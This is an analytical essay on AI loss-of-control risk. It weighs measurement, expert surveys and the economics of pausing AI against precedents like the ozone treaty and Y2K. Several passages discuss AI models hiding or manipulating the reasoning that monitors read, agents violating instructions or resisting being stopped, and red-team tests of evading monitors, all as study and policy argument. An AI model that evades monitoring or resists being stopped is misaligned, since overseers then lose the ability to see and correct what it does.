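Estimating the risk of loss of control requires estimating how likely the model itself is to act against people's wishes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring that likelihood. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only good at those benchmarks.

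### What companies keep to themselves

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most ambitious attempt so far to measure AI's contribution to its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

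Part of its conclusion rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, offers a less alarming explanation. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when it began training them to reason, so Anthropic may have got the same one-time gain a year later. METR instead estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this very uncertain.

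Readers can't settle this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help its competitors speed up. That may well be sincere, and publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger. But the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Nobody can repeat METR's work without Anthropic's permission, whereas other scientists could check the Antarctic ozone readings with their own instruments.

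Outside checks are still worth having. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's published evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy those methods. Outside scientists also have less to gain from speed than company employees do, and they could use the evidence to judge whether an evaluator had done a good job.

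### Capability thresholds and severity scales

A threshold does not need a probability. Governments or companies can agree in advance to take a certain action at a certain reading, as the asteroid warning network did with its 1% rule.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress shows how measurement can go wrong when the company does the measuring. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already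 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A threshold based on expectations has the advantage that it can take effect before the danger arrives. However, honest people could disagree for months about whether Anthropic had met it, whereas anyone can tell whether an ozone reading is below 220 Dobson units.

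Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers across the industry would agree not to pass a certain level, based on loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Lorica reports that Anthropic's concerns include giving laboratories a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has alignment problems of its own, and letting them spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

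Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could also game the measure by making a model slightly worse at predicting text without losing any ability that matters. He would rather cap compute, which is physical but tracks capability only loosely. A sensible limit would probably combine several measures, so that gaming one would not be enough to evade it.

A public severity scale could let officials compare near misses at different laboratories, and a rating could trigger use of the planned US–China channel for reporting incidents. An AI version of the Torino scale for asteroids would need a probability that nobody can supply, but the scale for nuclear accidents is easier to imitate because it rates events that have already happened. Its ratings run from 0 to 7 and are based on how much radiation escaped and how many layers of protection failed. A 1989 fire at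 Spain's Vandellòs power station released no radiation but was rated level 3 because it disabled important safety systems. An AI scale could likewise rate incidents by how many independent safeguards an agent got past, whether it resisted being stopped, and how easily people could undo what it did. But companies would have to report their failures honestly, and an outside body would have to assign the ratings.

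### Whether governments need an indicator to act

People who want faster action can reply that societies have often acted without a good indicator. American consumers gave up CFC sprays ten years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Computer owners repaired the Y2K fault with no indicator to track except the date. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning after the incidents of summer 2026, though they had no agreed measure to act on. People who want faster action can also cite climate change as evidence that a good indicator does not guarantee action, since governments had an excellent record of carbon dioxide and let emissions rise anyway.

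The reply is right that an indicator is neither necessary nor sufficient for a first step. But most of those first steps required little sacrifice or protected the people who took them. Limits on AI would require companies and governments to give up something valuable for a long time, and they will want to know whether the sacrifice is working. Governments could tighten the ozone treaty quickly because scientists kept taking measurements. A pause in AI development would also need a condition for ending it, and Stein-Perlman thinks nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Without a way to measure the danger, a pause is likely to end when the participants lose patience.

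### What measurement would make the signal clear

The indicators for AI only partly meet the condition of a vivid signal. Specialists can see capability rising quickly, and the public can see more incidents, but no one regularly measures the danger of losing control of AI.

Lorica plans to track how much model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring that work. Together, these measures could become a much better indicator. An auditor could plant known violations in the records of a company's AI agents and count how many the monitoring system catches. If it catches 80% of them and also flags 40 real violations per million tasks, then about 50 real violations occurred per million tasks and 10 went unnoticed. Real violations might be better hidden than planted ones, so the true number could be higher. Even so, this method measures behaviour during real work, where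 a model is less likely to detect a test.

If one outside body published that rate every few months for every frontier developer, along with the share of AI research that runs without human review, the public could see whether control was improving or worsening. The figures would not measure the probability of catastrophe, just as strontium levels in teeth did not measure the number of cancers. Developers would have to give auditors permanent access to their agents' records and let them publish the results unredacted.

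## Whether experts agree enough to act

Until auditors publish figures like these, governments will rely heavily on expert judgment. Experts may agree that a danger is possible but disagree about how likely it is or what to do about it. A researcher might accept that people could lose control of AI, put the chance at one in a thousand, and oppose any limit on training. Campaigners often cite agreement that the danger is possible as if experts also agreed on its likelihood and the right response.

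### Agreement that the danger is possible

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat.

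Surveys are better evidence of agreement than lists of signatures, which can't show how many people would have refused to sign. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The draft treaty quotes 38%, the bottom of that range, which means that 62% put the chance below 10%, though most researchers did not put it at zero.

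Most experts agree that a catastrophe from AI is possible, but a serious minority does not. Bengio and colleagues report that this minority expects either that AI will never gain the abilities needed to cause one or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Estimates of how likely it is

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who were asked this version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

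Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" that range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It warns that some people use the word to mean extinction and others use it to mean permanent disempowerment.

Estimates also cover different periods and make different assumptions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% over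 three years is about 33% a year. Williams's estimate is therefore much further from Hubinger's than the totals suggest, though it applies only under his condition.

People with a record of accurate forecasting tend to be less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for months and barely changed their estimates. Both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%, but AI reached it in July 2025. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, though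 being wrong about mathematics doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about less extreme harms. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

AI systems give much more similar estimates than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the 2023 question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This similarity shouldn't count as expert consensus, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

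### What wording and non-response do to the numbers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think it treats guesses as privileged knowledge and hides how uncertain researchers are. In a survey of 4,260 researchers, they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%.

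The survey paper concludes that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, but the answers don't fully support that. Someone can think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about disinformation, because it is already happening. Malicious use can also include catastrophic attacks. The survey was published in March 2026, but researchers answered it in the summer of 2024, before AI agents could do much on their own. It is good evidence of what researchers cared about then, but it doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was or what they think now.

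Wording affects the answers even when people are asked for a probability. In the 2023 survey, the median was higher, at 10%, among people whose version mentioned humans' inability to control AI. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard adapted the original question, adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges to choose from. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5%. Most of the gap between that and 16.2% is probably due to who attends such events, but the exact share is unknown.

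Researchers' decisions about whether to answer a survey can also skew its results. About 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 survey. If their answers averaged 16.2% and the other 85% would have averaged 5%, the average across everyone invited would be 6.7%. If the people who didn't answer would have averaged 20%, it would be 19.4%. AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should have attracted some who had no strong feelings about the subject, and it defends its methods in its *FAQ*. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and had a lower response. They invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited.

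### Disagreement about what to do

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed this too, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Those executives had agreed in 2023 that the danger deserved priority, but that did not commit them to any specific action.

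Governments normally wait for scientists to agree that something is dangerous before they restrict it, but the statement proposes restricting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Disagreement among experts would then be a reason to keep the ban, so anyone who accepts the proposal doesn't need the surveys to settle how likely harm is.

Researchers support some weaker measures. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two-thirds of researchers thought people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which both the 1,013 AI experts and the American public wanted more regulation. In a third survey, of 475 members of the main American AI association, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing human-level AI directly. These results don't show support for a ban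 or a cap on training, and experts who want resilience instead of restriction would agree with much of what the respondents favored.

### The bodies that assess the evidence

Two international groups now summarise the science for governments. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, drew on 96 experts nominated by 30 countries and three international organisations and was inspired by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). The second edition, published in February 2026, found that experts disagree about both the likelihood and the severity of loss of control.

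Bengio and colleagues worked with sceptics on their report. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser alongside Hinton, although the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any individual's views. China nominated an adviser. The United States backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to endorse the second.

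The UN General Assembly set up the other group, a panel of 40 scientists and experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating instructions is accumulating. The report represents a "broad consensus", and members did not have to endorse every point. "We can no longer say we did not know," the UN Secretary-General said at the launch, according to UN News (2026). But people who accept that reliable control methods are lacking can still disagree about the chance of disaster. Brookings reports that American officials took part only at working level when the panel presented its report to governments in Geneva that month.

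These groups also aren't fully independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more people worked on both.

The UN panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming, according to SpaceDaily, and like the IPCC it may inform policy but not recommend it. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, whereas no government has to approve what the AI panel writes. Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it hard to dispute the science later.

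The ozone panels have a more practical job. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years, using the panels' advice on the science, the effects of ozone loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. Members can then tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without negotiating a new one. An AI panel could advise on which safeguards work and what they cost, but it has no treaty to advise on.

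### Warnings from OpenAI and from Beijing

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But OpenAI's evaluations show that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any.

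Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns until governments or auditors can enforce shared safety standards. He also wants to build an automated AI researcher to work on alignment, and thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. His essay shows more agreement that the safety problem is unsolved than on how to solve it. Citing a second OpenAI post from the same day, Fortune (2026) reports that agents still needed human help on more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours.

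Hubinger's public statements changed in a similar direction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but worried about future ones. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued in September that America can't pause because China won't. The essay is some evidence that China's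 leaders see the danger, but it doesn't commit them to slowing down.

Chinese commentators do not all agree with *Qiushi* either. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI must not scare us", 2026) calls Pachocki's position contradictory because he would use an AI he can't understand to solve the problem of not understanding AI. It also argues that a country that slows down while behind will never catch up. That argument is about national interest and would apply even if Pachocki were right about the danger.

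### Whether insiders' warnings count

Employees of AI companies may exaggerate the danger. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors, and strict rules could keep out smaller competitors. Companies also don't always lobby for what their scientists recommend. Pachocki wants outside auditors to enforce safety standards, but the New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, says OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

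However, having an interest doesn't make someone wrong. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, but its scientists' calculations of ozone loss were sound. Some insiders have also acted against their own interests. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

A fair test of expert agreement is to exclude everyone who works for an AI developer. The UN panel's finding about control would still stand, since most of the panel's members are academics. The median in the 2023 survey would stay at or near 5%, because many of the respondents worked at universities. The warnings of catastrophe within a few years would lose much of their support. These warnings rely partly on unreleased models and internal results that outsiders can't examine, so they are a good reason to demand access to them but a weaker reason for a permanent ban.

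### How much agreement the precedents had

| Case, when action began | That harm is possible | How likely or how bad | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Agreed | Disputed, including the cause of the hole | Cut CFCs; pace disputed |
| Fallout, 1963 | Agreed | Disputed for low doses | Stop open-air tests; military cost disputed |
| Asteroids, 1998 | Agreed | Roughly agreed | Search the sky |
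| Y2K, 1998 | Agreed | Disputed | Repair the code; how much disputed |
| Climate, 1992 | Agreed | Disputed | Cut emissions; pace and cost disputed |
| AI, late 2026 | Mostly agreed | Disputed by a factor of thousands | Disputed: bans, pacing, audits or resilience |

Governments and firms acted on CFCs, fallout and Y2K while experts still disagreed about how bad the harm would be, so disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe is less of an obstacle to action than people often assume. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would mean about 30 million expected deaths by 2100, or roughly 400,000 a year. The equivalent estimate for large asteroids was 3,000 a year, which was enough to start a search. Although the AI figure is opinion, while the asteroid figure was based on physics, it could be a hundred times too high and still justify spending on tests and monitoring. Which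 experts are right matters much more for a proposal to stop training.

The last column shows a larger difference between AI and the precedents. In each earlier case, most experts knew what would reduce the danger. AI experts disagree about whether restricting powerful models would make people safer, and some think it would leave defenders weaker. Agreement on a remedy doesn't guarantee action, as the delay over climate change shows. But without agreement, each government can find respectable experts to support whatever it already wants to do.

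### What would settle it

AI partly meets the condition of scientific consensus by the standard used for the five precedents. A better survey would help a little. It would draw a random sample, follow up with people who didn't reply, and specify the outcome, the date and the policies respondents should assume. The UN panel could also state its confidence in its findings in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. The IPCC already does this, using "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%.

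The 2022 tournament suggests that more debate alone won't close the gap. Experts on each side would have to agree in advance on an experiment that could change their minds. For example, independent teams could spend several months trying to get a frontier model to do forbidden work without its developer's monitors noticing. If the teams kept failing as models improved, worried experts would have reason to lower their estimates. If they succeeded easily, sceptics who rely on monitoring would have to explain what else would keep the model under control.

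## What restraining AI would cost compared with past remedies

Even if experts agreed on how to make AI safer, governments would still ask what they would have to give up. They paid for most past remedies with money. Restraining AI would take some money too, but mostly it would mean going without the benefits of better AI, and nobody knows how large those would be.

### What the past remedies cost

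The best figures are for CFCs. In the late 1980s the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, because it would prevent millions of skin cancer deaths and cataracts. Sunstein (2007) uses these figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* to explain American support for the treaty. EPA's *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990 to 2010* (1999) estimated that the rules protecting the ozone layer in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments would cost $27 billion and bring $530 billion in benefits. The two studies cover somewhat different rules, which may explain part of the gap in benefits. Even the low end of the later study's range for benefits, $100 billion, is almost four times the cost.

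Y2K repairs cost the United States about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per person, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). The worldwide total is less certain. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000) reported that John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, put it at $200 billion. Slate cites estimates of $300–500 billion.

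Planetary defence is far cheaper. NASA spends roughly $300 million a year on it, and the DART mission cost about $325 million in total.

Of the past remedies, cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the expensive one. One influential forecast put the cost of the Kyoto Protocol to the United States at $325 billion. More recently, the UN's climate panel estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would leave world output in 2050 between 1.3% and 2.7% lower than it would otherwise be, not counting the damage avoided.

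| Remedy | Cost in 2026 dollars, rounded | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out, United States | $65–70 billion in total | 0.5% of one year's GDP |
| Y2K repairs, United States | $200 billion in total | 1% of one year's GDP |
| NASA's planetary defence | $0.3 billion a year | 0.001% each year |
| DART | $0.4 billion in total | 0.001% of one year's GDP |
| Kyoto Protocol, United States (forecast) | $830 billion in total | 5.5% of one year's GDP |
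| Limiting warming to 2°C, world | $1.5–3 trillion a year, at today's output | 1.3–2.7% by 2050 |

The 1963 test ban isn't in the table because it cost so little money. Digging shafts for underground tests cost more than dropping bombs from aircraft, and the United States paid to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. But the weapons laboratories mainly lost the chance to study how explosions in the air affect radar and missiles, as did their rivals.

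### How cost predicted what the United States did

Sunstein argues that the United States led the world on ozone but refused to join the Kyoto Protocol because American officials had a rough idea of what each treaty would cost Americans and how it would benefit them. The figures below are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for the Montreal Protocol and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

| Treaty | Cost to the United States | Benefit to it if all parties complied | Benefit to it if it acted alone |
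|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 21 | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Kyoto | 325 | 12 | 0 |

Cutting CFCs was worth it for the United States even if no other country did the same. The Kyoto Protocol looked like a bad deal for the country even if everyone complied, partly because it did not limit emissions from China or India. The Senate voted 80–2 in 1987 to ask President Reagan for strong action on ozone, and 95–0 in 1997 against a Kyoto-style treaty.

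Other countries behaved similarly. Britain resisted limits on CFCs, which it exported, but supported Kyoto, which required less of it. By 1997 Britain's emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level. Germany's were 10% below, because East German industry had collapsed. Russia's target allowed it to emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had fallen by 30%.

Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from two treaties, and the Kyoto figures were much less solid than those for Montreal. Kyoto's forecast cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, argues that far more activities cause climate change than ozone loss, and that Sunstein gives this basic difference too little weight.

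Orszag and Dinan (2008) raise another objection, which matters more for AI. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, they point out that the climate estimates replaced a small chance of enormous losses with a much smaller, certain loss. They suggest treating emission cuts as insurance, which people buy even though they will probably never claim on it. The case for restraining AI depends almost entirely on losses of this kind, so a government that leaves them out of its estimates will think nearly any limit too expensive.

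By Sunstein's reasoning, the American government would restrain AI if it expected Americans to gain more than they gave up. An AI catastrophe could kill Americans along with everyone else, so the possible benefit is closer to the Montreal Protocol's than to the Kyoto Protocol's, but the cost could easily be higher than Kyoto's. American restraint alone would also achieve less than it did with CFCs if Chinese developers, who are only months behind, carried on.

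### Why most of the cost is benefit given up

A pause in training stronger models would require little new spending. Developers would need fewer new chips and could keep selling their existing models. They would lose the income from the next models, and everyone else would miss out on those models' benefits.

The valuations of AI companies give some idea of the profits investors expect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Together that is about $3.4 trillion, or more than a tenth of annual American GDP. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, delaying all those profits by one year would reduce the combined valuation by about 9%, or $310 billion. That is about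 one and a half times what Americans spent on Y2K, in today's dollars. This estimate overstates the loss to the two companies, which could still sell their existing models, but it leaves out losses to chipmakers and the owners of data centres.

The gains to the public are much harder to estimate. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. At the other extreme, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year. AI might also cure diseases, which matters more than growth in deciding how much risk is worth taking.

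### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built models of two decisions about AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

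v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Official American figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, while Jones puts average consumption at around $40,000, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

Jones sets g at 10%, about five times normal American growth. If δ is 1%, people should keep using the AI until v reaches g/δ, which is 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption is worth the same to them however rich they already are. People should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do, and people should stop after four and a half years, having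 run a 4% risk. But if δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v, so people should not use the AI at all.

A second version of the model treats extinction as a single gamble at the start and lets AI lengthen lives. When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions make welfare proportional to

W = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the share of people who die each year. The 0.01 reflects how much people discount the future, adjusted for births.

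Without AI, Jones assumes 2% growth and a 1% death rate, so W is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, W is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise that only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, W rises to 458 and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

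The model can therefore justify either caution or a large gamble, depending on how AI affects health. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think the chance of extinction is worse. It leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Jones says may be the best choice. Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. He later found an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses, and with the corrected code a pause is optimal in some cases.

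### How much it is worth spending on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by limiting their activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. The pandemic is a useful precedent because the cost of restraining AI would also consist mostly of forgone benefits, though Americans accepted their losses after people had started dying.

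In the model, spending an amount x reduces the risk of extinction to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, half of which spending could remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He values a life at $10 million, roughly as American agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations.

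Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $5 trillion a year in the United States, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best amount is still 8.3% of GDP. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs.

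A third of the runs favoured spending nothing. Roughly speaking, this happens when three numbers multiply to less than one:

- the years available for spending
- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove
- the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP

In the main case, the three factors are 10, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3, and even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

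The second number is a guess, because nobody has measured how much safety a given sum buys. There also aren't enough trained researchers to spend $5 trillion a year well. Jones's result is more useful as an estimate of the value of effective safety work than as a budget. The same is true of Growiec and Prettner's finding that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid doom, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun thinks. They assume that the payment removes the risk completely, which no available programme is certain to do.

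Still, these figures are far larger than past spending. Even 1% of American GDP would be about $320 billion a year, a thousand times what NASA spends on planetary defence.

### What a one-year delay would have to achieve

Delaying AI is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what would be saved, is greater than the benefits lost. On Jones's figures, a life is worth $10 million, or about 118 years of income at American GDP per person. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about 1.18 years of income to each person.

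A one-year delay would lower people's incomes in every later year, because faster growth would start a year late. People whom better medicine would have saved during that year would also die. The low estimate below roughly follows Acemoglu on growth and is based on AI preventing one death in a hundred. The high estimate uses Jones's more optimistic assumptions. Both count 40 years of lost income, which is about how long the average American has left to live.

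| | Low benefits | High benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on growth | From 2% to 2.1% a year | From 2% to 10% a year |
| Effect of AI on deaths | 1% fewer | 50% fewer |
| Income lost through a one-year delay | 0.1% for 40 years, or 0.04 years of income | 7.5% for 40 years, or 3 years of income |
| Fall in risk needed to make up for the income | 0.03 percentage points | 2.6 percentage points |
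| Fall in risk needed to make up for the deaths | 0.01 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Break-even | About 0.04 percentage points | About 3.1 percentage points |

The high figure assumes that a 7.5% loss of income hurts rich people as much as poor people. If γ is 2, the same percentage loss hurts rich people less, and the break-even drops to about 1.2 percentage points. Counting future generations also lowers the break-even. In one variation, Jones gives them twice the weight of everyone alive today, which would cut both estimates in the table to a third.

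The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. Under the low estimate of benefits, removing a hundredth of that risk would more than justify a year's delay, while under the high estimate the delay would have to remove more than half of it. The median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38%. Removing about a ninth of that would justify the delay under the low estimate, but even removing all of it would not be enough under the high estimate.

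Two people can agree about the danger and still disagree about a one-year pause because one of them expects greater benefits from AI. The case for a pause also depends on what safety researchers would achieve in the extra year. If they learned to monitor the most capable models reliably, the pause could easily remove a tenth of the risk. If they spent the year waiting, the risk would be much the same when training resumed, and it could even be higher if a less careful developer had taken the lead in the meantime.

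### Whether delay would cost more lives than it saved

Opponents of a pause can fairly say that it would kill people. If AI could halve the world's death rate, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths. Long drug trials would not reduce this number much, since a cure found a year late would also reach patients about a year late.

The high estimate already includes these deaths, at Jones's slightly higher death rate of 1% a year. They add half a percentage point to the break-even, because a 0.5% chance of everyone dying leads to as many deaths, on average, as the certain death of 0.5% of the population. A year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction by more than half a point would save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay. Half a point is probably also too high, because most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure would give them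 fewer extra years than the average person has left. A pause on the largest general models could also let researchers keep using and improving specialised medical systems.

Jones has a more extreme result. If people care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, and AI halves the death rate, a risk of extinction above 90% can be worth taking, because every later generation would also live longer. This is a serious argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a short pause, because it compares using AI now with never using it. With a one-year delay, only the people who died during that year would miss out on a longer life, and later generations would still get theirs.

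Some economists think delay could increase the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes the argument that faster technological progress can bring safety sooner. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great danger but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on safety. Getting through this period faster could reduce the total risk, but only if safety improves at least as fast as the danger grows. The September warning from OpenAI's chief scientist suggests that safety is falling behind.

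### Cheap measures and costly ones

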